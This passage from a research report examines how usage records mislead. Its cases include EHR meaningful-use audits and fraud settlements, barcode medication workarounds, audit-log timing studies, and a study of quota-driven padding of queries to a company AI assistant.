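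Only one of the 14 had clearly used certified software too little. The programme required at least half of a professional's patient visits to take place at locations with certified software, and that person's share was under 20%. If the three without visit data had also used it too little, the total would be four in 100.

A sample of 100 is enough for a rough estimate of the overall error rate. The auditors' 90% confidence interval ran from $402 million to $1,056 million, or about 7% to 17% of payments. The sample is too small to show how common the rarer problem was, because one case in 100 is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from nearly zero to about 5%, or from a handful of professionals to more than 12,000. The auditors also left out people whom a CMS contractor had already audited or who were under investigation, which probably removed some of the worst cases.

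The Inspector General's office blamed the errors partly on CMS, which had checked few of the documents behind the attestations. CMS replied that it already audited the providers it considered risky. The Inspector General's office answered that those audits weren't catching errors like the ones in its sample, and it still recommended reviewing randomly chosen attestations.

### Invented use and faulty counters

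An audit of documents can also miss people who have the right paperwork but barely use the software. Shelby Regional Medical Center in Texas received $785,655 after its finance chief, Joe White, attested in November 2012 that it was a meaningful user. According to Qui Tam Quarterly (2022), staff had barely used the software while treating patients, so White told them to copy information into it from paper records only to meet the criteria. This was quota-filling use. The entries were real events in the software and may have been accurate, but they came too late to help anyone make a decision. An office worker who pastes finished letters into a chatbot at the end of the month does much the same. White pleaded guilty to making a false statement and was sentenced to 23 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Texas (*Former Shelby County Hospital CFO Sentenced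 in EHR Incentive Case*).

Staff at 21st Century Oncology, a chain of cancer clinics based in Florida, went further and fabricated reports of software use, adding the vendor's logo to make them look genuine, according to the Justice Department's *21st Century Oncology to Pay $26 Million*. The reports were meant to support the company's false attestations about its doctors' use of the software. The case came to light because the company told the government that it had knowingly submitted the false attestations. The settlement also covered unrelated claims about payments to doctors, so the $26 million was not for the false attestations alone.

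In other cases the alleged fault lay in the software, and the doctors using it may have attested in good faith. Products had to pass a certification test before their users could claim payments. Among other things, the software had to be able to retrieve any drug code from a complete standard database. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, instead typed the 16 codes that the test required directly into its program. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* adds that the software did not accurately record users' actions in its audit log and, in certain situations, did not reliably check for drug interactions. The company and some of its employees settled in 2017 without any finding of liability. If the allegations were right, a doctor could truthfully report having switched on the interaction checks while some patients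 went unchecked, and investigators could not have relied on the audit log to verify what had happened.

Two years later another vendor, Greenway Health, settled allegations about a counting error. An earlier version of its software had miscalculated the percentage of visits after which patients received a summary. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million*, the government alleged that Greenway knew about the error and left it uncorrected so that its customers would receive their payments. Again there was no finding of liability, and the settlement also covered other allegations. A vendor has little reason to look for overcounting when high counts please its customers. Companies that sell AI assistants and also supply the figures employers use to judge those assistants have a similar conflict of interest.

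### Attested use and better care

The programme's records were weak evidence of whether patients benefited. Professionals had to report six measures of care quality, but could choose three from a list of 38. Only about a quarter of Medicare attestations from 2011 to 2013 reported how many patients with hypertension had their blood pressure under control, according to *Using Electronic Clinical Quality Measure Reporting for Public Health Surveillance*. GAO urged the health department to make such data more reliable and to adopt measures focused on outcomes. In 2017, GAO found that the department still had no outcome measures for its efforts to give patients online access.

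Outside researchers therefore compared attested use with separate records of care. Murphy and colleagues summarise the earlier results for hospitals. Studies of patient satisfaction contradicted one another, and researchers had not found that achieving meaningful use changed spending per patient or operating margins. The evidence that electronic records make care safer was stronger, but it came largely from comparing hospitals that had full systems with those that had little or nothing, so it supports having the software more than scoring well on the programme's measures.

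Murphy and colleagues asked whether hospitals that far exceeded the thresholds did better than those that barely passed. They compared use in 2016 with 14 outcomes covering patient satisfaction, spending and infections, adjusting for differences such as size, location and teaching status. For hospitals in the middle of the range, a score ten percentage points higher on electronic medication orders was associated with about one percentage point more patients giving the hospital the top rating, while a score ten points higher on electronic laboratory orders was associated with about one point fewer. These baseline estimates come from a model that let the associations differ between major software vendors. In the same estimates, the share of patients who viewed their records online had no statistically significant association with any of the 14 outcomes.

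Other differences between the hospitals may well explain both results, since it is hard to see why ordering drugs by computer would please patients and ordering blood tests by computer would annoy them. The study also covered only one year and had no death rates, which the government had not released for 2016. Its results are still a reason not to treat a higher usage score as a sign of a better hospital. For office-based doctors, Alammari, Banta and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful Use of Electronic Health Records and Ambulatory Healthcare Quality Measures*, likewise described the evidence linking meaningful use to better care as limited.

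## Direct observation: hospital workarounds and tests of hospital logs

The meaningful-use auditors mostly checked one set of records against another. Researchers who follow nurses around a ward can compare the records with what the nurses did for each dose. Barcode checks on medicines suit this method well because hospital rules set out every step and the software logs each scan.

### How a barcode check works

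The check is meant to confirm that the right patient gets the right drug, in the right dose, by the right route and at the right time. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, describe how a nurse should carry it out:

1. Scan their own badge to open the system.
2. Collect the medicines from the supply area.
3. Compare the labels with the patient's medication record on the screen.
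4. Scan the barcode on each medicine.
5. Scan the barcode on the patient's wristband.
6. Give the medicine.
7. Record having given it.

If the patient, the medicine and the doctor's order don't match, the software sounds an alarm or displays a warning. The nurse can then heed the alert, perhaps by fetching a different drug, or override it and enter a reason. Nurses can also override the check when a barcode won't scan. The software logs every alert, override and dose.

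The wristband scan protects patients only if the nurse does it at the bedside. The scanner can't detect whether the barcode it reads is on a patient's wrist or on a wall.

### The barcode on the doorjamb

Koppel and colleagues studied these checks between 2003 and 2006 at five American hospitals, one a large teaching hospital in the Midwest and the other four part of an East Coast group. They watched nurses at two of the hospitals, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in one hospital's analysis of how the process could fail, and examined a month of override logs from the East Coast group. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Seven types skip a step, one changes the order of the steps, and seven alter the procedure in some other way.

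Some staff kept extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes on computer carts, doorjambs, clipboards or the scanner itself, or wore several on a sleeve. If a nurse scans a copy of Mr Adams's barcode on a doorjamb and then gives his tablets to the man in the next bed, the log will show the right patient, drug, dose and time, with no alert, just as it would after a proper check. The timing may occasionally reveal the workaround, for instance if the log shows one nurse scanning patients in three different rooms within ten seconds, but not if the nurse scans each copy just before giving the medicine.

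Several other workarounds also produce ordinary-looking records.

| What the nurse does | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Gives a medicine without scanning the wristband | An override, with a reason |
| Scans a copy of the wristband barcode | A correct patient scan |
| Scans one packet twice instead of scanning two packets | Two correct medication scans |
| Records a tablet as given before the patient swallows it | A dose given |
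| Gets a colleague to confirm a high-risk drug without looking at it | A completed double-check |

Koppel and colleagues list the logs as a source for only three of their 15 types of workaround. Two of these involve skipping a scan, and in the third the nurse gives part of a dose but records the full dose. They found the other 12 through observation, interviews, meetings and the failure analysis.

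The override rates understate how often nurses departed from the procedure, because they count only departures that nurses declared to the software. Scanning a copied barcode triggers no alert, so it makes the hospital's record look better. In December 2005, nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of about 308,000 medication administrations, and they overrode 4.2% of about 142,000 patient checks. The second figure is not a share of patients, since one patient may have many checks in a month.

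The reasons nurses entered are not very informative either. For more than three quarters of the medication overrides with a usable reason, nurses reported only that something wouldn't scan, not whether the barcode, the scanner or the software was to blame. For patient checks, 60% of the reasons given were a missing or unreadable wristband. The researchers saw plenty of real obstacles, so these reasons shouldn't be dismissed as excuses. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, labels reminding staff to scan covered some medicine barcodes, batteries died, and some carts were too big to fit through the door.

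The study didn't measure how common each workaround was or whether any of them harmed patients. The nurses also knew someone was watching them use the system, which probably made them follow the rules more closely than usual.

### Workarounds in most administrations

A later Dutch study, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), did measure how often workarounds occurred. It used observations from four of the eight Dutch hospitals that had barcode checks when the study was planned. Trained pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses, who knew they were being observed but not exactly why. After each round, the students compared their notes with the hospital's procedures. They recorded at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 medication administrations (62.7%).

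Many of these workarounds would show up in a log. Procedural workarounds, such as not scanning at all, made up 36% of the cases, and the log would normally have no scan for those doses. Another 28% involved the patient scan, often because the patient had no barcoded wristband. That scan would also be missing from the log, unless the nurse scanned a copy of the patient's barcode somewhere else. A further 11% involved the medication scan. Some of these were ignored alerts, which software can record. Others were scanning too early or scanning several patients' medicines together, which the software would probably record as normal. The published breakdown doesn't describe the remaining quarter.

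Skipped scans are therefore much easier to find in a log than fake ones. A nurse who doesn't scan the wristband leaves a gap that a manager can see and investigate. Under pressure to meet a scanning target, the same nurse might tape a copy of the barcode to the cart and scan that instead, which would raise the scanning rate without making the patient any safer. Neither study tested such a target, but both show that staff could meet one with little effort.

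Workarounds were more common when nurses were busy, occurring in 45% of administrations on shifts with five or fewer patients per nurse and 85% on shifts with six or more. After adjusting for the time of day, type of ward and several other factors, van der Veen and colleagues estimated that the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on the busier shifts (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 10.8). The four hospitals used different software and averaged between four and seven patients per nurse, so other differences between the hospitals may explain some of the gap. Still, workload is a plausible cause because scanning takes time. Nurses with more than two years' experience used workarounds about as often as newer colleagues, which suggests that training beginners wouldn't solve the problem.

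In an earlier paper on the same observations, the research group found that workarounds were associated with medication errors. The workarounds may not have caused the errors, because a rushed nurse may both skip a scan and pick up the wrong packet. Still, the association gives managers reason not to dismiss missing scans as a formality.

### Real events, wrong inferences

Doctors' workarounds cause different problems for anyone reading a log. Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, looked for workarounds that persisted in one Dutch internal medicine department two years after it got a new EHR. From 17 interviews and observations of six users, they identified 11 workarounds. Two changed the order of work inside the system, five concerned how people entered data, and four took place outside the system.

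The names, actions and times in an audit log can all mislead. Support staff said that some clinicians shared their login details, so the log can record the wrong person. Several doctors clicked the button to start a patient's visit before the patient arrived, because the software wouldn't let them order blood tests until they had clicked it. The log records the click correctly, but a researcher who treats it as the start of the appointment will be wrong. If the patient never turns up, the hospital may still send a bill for the tests.

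One nurse described emptying a catheter bag at 11 pm and entering the time as 9:59 pm, because the system closed its daily totals at ten. An investigator could check that entry against the audit log, which should show when the nurse typed it. A doctor admitted making up an answer to get past a compulsory question and prescribe a drug. The audit log would not help in that case, because the software recorded a completed field at the correct time and under the correct name.

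Other habits left the log incomplete. Staff made notes on paper, kept patient summaries in Word and planned admissions in Excel. Some doctors approved a medicine over the phone and entered the order later, so the EHR did not show their decision until then. A log from this department would miss some real work and include some invented data, and the two errors would not necessarily cancel out.

Most of this evidence comes from what people told the interviewers. The researchers saw only four of the 11 workarounds, and the evidence of made-up entries comes from one doctor and one nurse. The study is good evidence that workarounds and made-up entries happen, but it can't show how often.

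*Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* (Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues, 2017) examined why hospital staff use workarounds. The researchers recorded about 200 hours of video and audio at a Dutch university hospital and interviewed the 47 staff they had observed. They sorted the reasons into 15 kinds. Some were about the user, such as not knowing how to do something or copying a colleague's habit. Others were about the software, the task or the hospital's policies. For example, a doctor who wanted to prescribe 3.75 mg of prednisone found only 2.5 mg and 5 mg on the menu. In other cases the system required information that neither the doctor nor the patient had. *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers, 2022) reviewed 62 studies and added seven more reasons, including distrust of a new system and constant interruptions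 on fast-paced wards.

Few of these reasons involve raising a count, but they weaken the record in the same way as quota-filling. If a system accepts any answer in a required field, a completed field is poor evidence that someone knew the answer.

### When the workaround is the better choice

Workarounds aren't always bad care. Koppel and colleagues found none that were malicious, and note that some may benefit patients. A nurse with an urgent medicine may reasonably give it before looking for a scanner that works. Another nurse, interviewed for the Boonstra study, left the noisy computer cart outside at night and took only the scanner into the room so that patients could sleep, although this meant the nurse couldn't see a warning on the screen in the corridor. Blijleven and colleagues mention doctors who order the wrong drug on purpose because the resulting alert suggests the right one,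 and these orders look like prescribing errors in the log.

There is also decent evidence that barcode checks help when nurses use them properly. In the year to May 2007, staff at the four East Coast hospitals Koppel studied apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 mismatch alerts, or nearly four per 1,000 scans. For example, they switched the medicine or the patient. Some of those mismatches may have been harmless, but probably not all of them were.

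Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, watched nurses on six wards of a Rotterdam university hospital before and after it introduced barcode checks. Errors fell from 19.5% of administrations to 15.8%, and potentially harmful errors fell from 44 to 5. The hospital had also started using a machine to pack medicines into labelled single doses, and the study had no comparison wards, so the improvement can't be attributed to scanning alone. After the change, nurses scanned the patient's barcode in only 13.6% of administrations, so wristband checks probably didn't cause much of the improvement.

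After barcodes arrived on those wards, nurses signed electronically for 96.6% of administrations but scanned the medicine in only 55.9%. A manager who used electronic signatures to track adoption would have concluded that the new system was a near-total success, even though the signature rate was already 95.2% beforehand. Jessurun and colleagues suggest that technical trouble, lack of time and poor fit with the ward's routine may explain the low scanning rates. They also cite a 2021 Norwegian study in which Alma Mulac and colleagues observed departures from hospital policy on barcode checks.

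After the main analysis, the researchers compared error rates for scanned and unscanned medicine once the barcodes were in use. Errors occurred in 13.0% of administrations with scanned medicine and 19.5% of those with unscanned medicine. The rate was a third lower with scanned medicine, but this comparison can't show that scanning caused the difference.

One problem is that the errors include doses that nurses forgot to give. Nurses are unlikely to scan a medicine they have forgotten, so almost all of these omissions (30 of 33) were in the unscanned group. If we remove the omissions from both groups, the error rates become about 12.7% and 16.0%, and the gap shrinks by half. For the three scanned omissions, the software recorded a scan even though the patient didn't get the dose, but these were only 0.3% of scanned doses.

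The groups probably also differed in other ways. Mistakes of technique, such as giving a drug too fast, were somewhat more common with scanned medicine (7.0%) than with unscanned medicine (4.9%). Scanning a packet shouldn't affect how fast a nurse gives the drug, so the two groups may have contained different mixes of medicines. Nurses may also scan more when they have time to be careful in other ways. All five potentially harmful errors involved unscanned medicine, but five is a very small number. Scanning probably prevents some errors, especially wrong or unordered drugs, but a randomised comparison would be needed to measure how many.

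### Turning clicks into minutes

Researchers also use hospital logs to measure how long clinicians spend on the computer. Every entry has a time on it, but the gaps between entries are hard to interpret.

Suppose a doctor clicks five times, at 9:00:00, 9:00:04, 9:00:34, 9:02:34 and 9:09:14. To work out how long the doctor used the software, an analyst has to choose an inactivity cut-off, the longest gap between clicks that still counts as use.

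| Gaps that count as use | Time using the software |
|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Under 45 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Under 5 minutes | 2 minutes 34 seconds |
| All gaps between the first and last click | 9 minutes 14 seconds |

According to the 2022 review of 102 studies by Rule and colleagues, the software company Epic counts use only while clicks or keystrokes come less than five seconds apart. Its competitor Cerner allows 45 seconds, and also counts any minute with enough typing, clicking or mouse movement. Researchers who did their own calculations used cut-offs from 30 seconds to five minutes. Short cut-offs leave out quiet reading, and long ones include time spent examining the patient.

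Nobody can tell which row of the table is right without knowing what the doctor was doing at the time. Studies also use different cut-offs and units, which makes their results hard to compare. Seventeen of the studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed used the researchers' own measures of time in the EHR, but only five of those shared both a cut-off and a unit, such as minutes per day, with another study. Epic's figures are consistent with one another, so they are useful for tracking a hospital over time, but they may still be inaccurate.

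The analyst must then decide which task each click belonged to. If a doctor opens a patient's blood results while answering that patient's message, the time could count as reviewing the record or as dealing with the inbox. Vendors count only the time on inbox screens, while some researchers count all the time between opening a message and replying to it, including interruptions such as phone calls and breaks. Of 37 studies that reported time on particular tasks, 16 explained how they had matched clicks to tasks or said that the vendor had done it.

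### How often anyone checked

Most researchers did not validate these measures. *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity* (Rule, Chiang and Hribar, 2019) reviewed 85 earlier studies and found that 19 (22%) had validated their results in some way, including nine (11% of the total) that used direct observation. The later review covered 102 studies, of which eight included any validation. Most of those eight relied on clinicians' own accounts or on other records such as phone location data, and only one compared logged time with screen recordings.

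Vendors may have done more validation than they have published. One study cited a Cerner validation that compared the company's measures with direct observation of 337 clinicians in five health systems, which would be larger than most published validations. The results were still unpublished as of the 2022 review, so hospitals and researchers were using the measures without being able to see how large the errors were.

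The published comparisons found errors in both directions. In one study, the log showed a doctor spending 4.3 minutes per visit on the computer when observers measured 3.0, an overestimate of 43%. In another, it showed 1.6 minutes when observers measured 2.4, an underestimate of 33%. Errors this large could easily hide the effect of new software that saves a doctor half a minute per patient. At a Canadian mental health hospital, staff ran ten scripted sessions in a test copy of the EHR and checked eight of the usage measures it produced. The discrepancies ranged from 9% to 60%.

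Screen recordings avoid some of the guesswork because the researcher can see what the user was doing on the computer during each gap. Sinha, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU*, used them to check audit-log times in a 36-bed children's intensive care unit at Stanford. The logged and recorded times correlated strongly, meaning that clinicians with more logged time also tended to have more recorded time, so the log could rank them well. The correlation alone doesn't show that the logged minutes were right, because a log that doubled everyone's time would correlate perfectly. The recordings also can't show whether a clinician was looking at the screen.

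### Which measures held up

Logs were more accurate for events with a clear beginning and end. Rule, Chiang and Hribar report three comparisons of appointment length, in which the logs were 4% too high, 14% too low and 29% too high. An error of 29% is still sizeable, but the range is much narrower than for computer time per visit. Log-based appointment lengths seem accurate enough to tell a clinic with ten-minute appointments from one with twenty-minute appointments, provided that doctors don't start visits early, as they did in Boonstra's hospital.

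Log-in and log-off times matched direct observation most closely. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared observers' timings of 101 clinic visits with the audit log. The two differed by an average of 0.2 minutes for doctors' log-ins (standard deviation 1.5) and 0.3 minutes for their log-offs (standard deviation 1.9). If the log-in and log-off errors were unrelated, the logged length of a single session would typically be off by a couple of minutes, which matters for a short visit. Across many visits, most of the error would cancel out, leaving an average difference of about half a minute.

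Simple classifications of clicks may also be fairly accurate. One study in the earlier review checked its categories against direct observation and found that it had assigned 5.9% of logged actions to the wrong activity. However, it was the only one of the 85 studies to report such a figure, and a scheme that works in one clinic may fail in another that uses different screens. The weakest measures required guessing what someone did between clicks. Companies have to make the same guess when they measure how long staff spend working with an AI assistant.

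The people in these timing studies generally had nothing to gain from a higher figure. Doctors don't earn a bonus for minutes spent in the EHR, and many would like to spend fewer. But an employee with a target for time spent using AI could leave a chat window open or click every few seconds to raise the figure, and no choice of cut-off would make the logged time an accurate measure of work.

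## A usage quota with every query logged: the Chinese medical-device company

In 2025 a large Chinese medical-device company threatened to fine about 5,000 staff if they didn't send enough queries to its AI assistant. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong later obtained the full text and time of every query. Gong and colleagues used these logs to examine how staff met the quota and which queries disappeared when the company halved it.

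### The assistant and the quota

MedTech Corp, the researchers' pseudonym for the company, employs around 9,000 people. On 1 March 2025 it opened the assistant to everyone outside the production line. The assistant ran on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, which the company had adapted using its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory archives. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could get a customer profile and a tailored pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes of searching by hand. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), an earlier case note on the same company, reports that help with drafting emails raised response rates in international sales from 30% to 55%, but it doesn't explain how these rates were measured.

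By the end of March, only 14.8% of staff had sent the assistant even one query. On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all non-production staff to send at least 200 queries a month. Staff who missed the target once would get a formal warning, and those who missed it repeatedly would be fined RMB 200, about 2% of average monthly pay. According to the case note, the warnings applied only to people who sent fewer than 180 queries, or 90% of the target.

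The share of staff who had ever sent a query then rose quickly, reaching 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. It was 72.7% at the end of December, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「社内AIを月200回使え、未達は罰金」の結末* (2026), a Japanese press report on the study.

These figures also show that about four in ten staff had never tried the assistant after three months of compulsory use. The fine may have been too small to persuade them. At about 170 working hours a month, a fine of 2% of pay equals roughly three and a half hours' wages. An employee who had made no queries would need almost that long to meet the quota at one minute per query.

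### How staff reached 200

Under the 200-query target, 12% of employees' nonzero monthly query counts were exactly 200 and 95% were 220 or lower. Employees rarely went far beyond the target, but the 95% also includes people who stopped far short of it.

The spike at 200 is the bunching that the quota model in the theory section predicted, but if warnings started only below 180, staff could have stopped at 180 without penalty. They seem to have aimed for the number in the announcement, perhaps because they didn't know about the leeway or didn't trust it. The assistant displayed each person's running total for the month, so they could easily stop at exactly 200.

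The timing also suggests that many people were making queries to meet the quota. Spread evenly over a month of 19 workdays, each day would have had about 5.3% of the queries. Instead, each day in the first half of the month had about 3%, and each of the last few days had 7% to 8%. Ordinary month-end work can't fully explain this, because the late rush was weaker under the lower target.

The query text is the most direct evidence. Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries repeated an earlier one or had nothing to do with work.

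### How the researchers sorted the queries

Gong and colleagues counted a query as repeated only if it exactly matched an earlier query by the same employee in the same month. This conservative test misses most of the easy ways to pad a count. An employee who changes one word each time, copies a colleague's questions or reuses last month's list produces no repeats. The first copy of a repeated query doesn't count as a repeat, so someone who pastes the same work question 200 times still gets credit for one work-related query.

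The test can also flag honest use, because people sometimes repeat a question after a poor answer, or might type "continue" twice in a month. The researchers reply that repeats clustered near the monthly deadline and became rarer when the target fell, although the assistant hadn't changed.

To judge whether a query was about work, they used a newer DeepSeek model. It read each query along with the employee's position, department and branch and a description of the company's business, but not the date, the target or the employee's results. It then chose one of three categories:

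- **Clearly work-related:** for example, how to plan a trial batch for a new production line.
- **Generic or weakly work-related:** for example, why columns in a spreadsheet no longer line up.
- **Personal or off-task:** for example, whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in deep-sea fish.

The second category held only about 3% of queries, and the main analysis counts it as work.

Three people then labelled 1,000 randomly chosen queries using the same information. The model's agreement with the majority of them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.815. Kappa adjusts for the agreement that two labellers would reach by luck:

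κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of queries on which they agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. If chance would have produced 60% agreement, a kappa of 0.815 would mean they agreed on about 93% of queries. The three people agreed with one another slightly more, scoring 0.872 on a version of kappa for several labellers.

In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue that researchers should also use a human-labelled sample to correct their final estimates. In examples from finance and political economy, they found that changing the model or the wording of its instructions could change the size of an estimate and even reverse its sign. Gong and colleagues used their sample to check agreement, then repeated the analysis with a second measure that didn't rely on a model's judgement. It scored how similar each query's text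 was to descriptions of the company and the employee's job. Average relevance on this measure also rose when the target fell, so the main pattern probably doesn't depend on the choice of classifier.

Some errors could still have affected the comparison between targets. The model read each query without the rest of the conversation, so it could have marked "make it shorter" as off-task even if the employee was drafting a customer letter. Prompts became clearer after the target fell. If the model then made fewer of these mistakes, the drop in off-task queries would look larger than it was.

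A more serious problem is that the model classified queries by topic, not by why employees sent them. Its instructions treated a single term from the employee's field as clearly work-related, so a salesperson who typed "stent" and ignored the answer would have added one work-related query to the log. Three careful readers could agree on such labels, giving a high kappa, even though the queries were filler. The 31% therefore probably underestimates quota-filling use, even though it includes some honest repeats and personal questions that people wanted answered.

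### The memo that only some branches followed

In July 2025 headquarters cut the target from 200 queries to 100 because branches had complained that meeting it took too long. Headquarters didn't look at the logs before deciding. The chief executive's office announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and branches disagreed about whether the memo was binding. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July and eight more between August and December. The other 15 kept the 200-query target until at least the end of the year.

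This confusion let the researchers compare staff under different targets in the same month. Suppose average use in a branch that switches falls from 100 queries to 65, while use in a branch that keeps the old target falls from 90 to 85. The second branch suggests that use would have fallen by five anyway, so the estimated effect of the switch is −35 − (−5) = −30. This method is called difference-in-differences. The researchers applied it to about 44,000 employee-months (one employee's record for one month) with this equation:

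Yᵢⱼₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β LowerTargetⱼₜ + εᵢⱼₜ

Y is the outcome, such as the number of queries, for employee i in branch j in month t. αᵢ is the employee's usual level, which removes lasting differences between employees, such as a keen engineer and a reluctant accountant. λₜ removes anything that affected the whole company in a given month, such as a long public holiday. LowerTarget is 1 if the branch was using the 100-query target that month and 0 otherwise, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The researchers want to estimate β, the average change in the outcome when a branch moves to the lower target.

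β is a fair estimate of the effect only if use in the branches that switched would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the others. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, explain that the two groups can start at different levels as long as this holds. Here the levels do look different. Between March and June, staff averaged 88 queries a month in branches that later switched and 67 in those that never did. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 42 branches even a large gap may not be.

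The two groups showed no sign of diverging before the switch. But Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often miss real differences in trend, and *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) notes that they are riskier to rely on when the earlier period is short and noisy. The 19 branches that switched in July had spent only three months under the quota before that.

The logs provide better support for the comparison. Counts clustered around 200 until a branch switched to the new target and then moved towards 100, while many people in branches that hadn't switched kept stopping near 200. Staff were evidently responding to their own branch's target and not to news from elsewhere. However, the branches that switched announced the change in notices or meetings, and the others made no such announcement, so β includes any effect of reminding people about the assistant.

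### Which queries disappeared

The lower target reduced use by 28.7 queries per employee per month, about 30% of the average. Repeated or off-task queries fell by 26.0, about 90% of the decline. Non-repeated, work-related queries fell by 2.7, which was not statistically significant.

| Version of the analysis | All queries | Repeated or off-task | Non-repeated, work-related | Monthly sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
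| Main estimate | −28.7 | −26.0 | −2.7 | +7% |
| Branches that had already switched not used for comparison | −31.4 | −26.7 | −4.7 | +8% |
| Only staff employed throughout the period | −28.3 | −25.8 | −2.5 | +9% |
| Month of the switch left out | −25.3 | −24.4 | −0.9 | +7% |
| Separate trend for each branch | −32.0 | −23.3 | −8.7 | +8% |

The second row addresses a known weakness of the equation. When branches switch at different times, the standard method partly compares late switchers with branches that have already switched. This can distort the result if the effect varies between branches or over time. Avoiding those comparisons changed the result little.

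The drop in repeated and off-task queries is large in every row, but whether work use held steady is much less certain. The main estimate is −2.7, with a 95% confidence interval from −14.2 to +7.5. Branches that later switched had averaged about 63 non-repeated, work-related queries per employee per month, so the data are compatible with a fall of more than a fifth or with some increase.

The estimated fall in work-related queries is largest, at 8.7 a month, when each branch is allowed its own trend. This fall is significant only at the 10% level and makes up 27% of the total decline. Separate trends allow for the possibility that usage was already changing differently across branches. But with so few months of data before the switch, it is hard to separate a branch's trend from the effect of the target, so there is no strong reason to prefer this estimate to the main one.

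Even the least favourable version suggests that the company lost far fewer work-related queries than a manager would have expected from the average mix. Under the old target, 69% of queries were non-repeated and work-related, so with a proportional cut, about 20 of the 28.7 lost queries would have been of this kind.

The small average change also obscures opposite changes in two groups. One group is the employees who had logged between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old target.

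| Change in monthly queries | Previously near 200 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −59.3 | +1.4 |
| Repeated or off-task | −39.3 | −12.9 |
| Non-repeated, work-related | −20.0 | +14.3 |

People who had been near the old target made 20 fewer work-related queries a month. Either they lost some useful work under the lower target, or many of those queries had been filler on a work topic. The second explanation seems more likely, because this group showed the clearest signs of querying to meet the quota. The split between groups is less reliable than the overall result, because the analysis applies the same month effects to both groups. If heavy users were cutting back everywhere while late starters were increasing their use, some of that change would appear here as an effect of the target.

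People who had tried the assistant before the quota existed also padded their counts. After the switch, they sent about 38 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month and 15 fewer work-related ones. Their early interest was real, but they didn't have enough work-related queries to fill a quota of 200.

Queries also became more specific. The classifier scored each query's relevance from 1 to 10, and a 10 required a concrete daily task with details such as a named product and a particular customer or dataset. Monthly non-repeated queries with this score rose by 11.5, from an average of about 15 in the branches that later switched. Work-related queries fell slightly overall, so the vaguer ones must have fallen by around 14.

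One possible reason is that a query quota rewards people for splitting up their requests. An employee who needs a sales pitch can ask separately for the product's features, the hospital's needs, an opening line and so on, and record five queries. With a lower target, the same person might put everything into one detailed prompt. There would then be fewer work-related queries, and their average relevance would rise, even if the assistant was doing the same amount of work. Gong and colleagues don't test this, but it fits their finding that prompts became clearer.

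### Sales went up, but it isn't clear why

The researchers had individual results only for sales staff, whose monthly sales rose by about 7% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 15%) after their branch moved to the lower target. This part of the study covers more than 500 people in only eight branches. The number of branches matters more than the number of people because the target changed for a whole branch at a time. A good year in one region could therefore have distorted the result, though dropping any single branch left the estimate close to 7%.

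The interval comes from a wild cluster bootstrap, a resampling method researchers often use when they have few groups. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) notes that such methods can perform badly when very few groups receive the treatment, but that the usual version then tends to miss real effects rather than find false ones. The increase is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, although its true size could be much smaller than 7%.

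Time saved doesn't easily explain an effect this large. Sales staff sent about 30 fewer queries a month, which at three minutes each would save 90 minutes, or less than 1% of a working month. Those minutes may have been unusually valuable if the rush to meet the quota came just when salespeople were trying to close deals. Gong and colleagues suggest this and two other explanations, that staff spent less time on filler generally and that they used the assistant better, but they can't separate the three with their data.

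The study's figures also leave most of the increase in sales unexplained. It compared each salesperson's months with one another and found that each additional repeated or off-task query was associated with about 0.025% lower sales, and each additional work-related query with about 0.018% higher sales. Among sales staff, the switch cut repeated or off-task queries by 27.9 a month and work-related queries by 2.3. Given those associations, these cuts would predict a rise in sales of roughly 0.7%, a tenth of the estimated effect. The associations aren't causal and may understate the harm from repeated or off-task queries, but something else probably contributed, such as better morale or an unrelated change in the branches that switched.

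The evidence linking heavy overall use to lower sales has weakened. In the January case note, Gong and colleagues reported that more total queries were associated with lower sales. In the September paper, the association between total queries and sales is close to zero and not statistically significant, and a clear pattern appears only when the two kinds of query are separated. A sales manager who saw only the monthly totals would have learned almost nothing about who was selling more.

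### Did the quota get people to experiment?

Gong and colleagues argue that making the assistant available had not been enough to get most people to try it, and that the quota overcame this reluctance. In April, the first full month of the quota, 31.2% of staff used the assistant for the first time, twice as many as in March. Another 9.1% did so in May. The researchers warn that too low a target might not have this effect.

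The company imposed the quota on every branch at once, so it had no comparison group to show how many people would have started anyway. The assistant was a month old, and some staff would surely have tried it as word spread. But first use doubled immediately after the company threatened warnings and fines, so the quota probably caused much of the increase. *Incentive Structures for AI Technology Adoption*, a trial listed in a social science registry, could measure such effects more directly because its design randomly assigns whole engineering teams to one of three incentive schemes.

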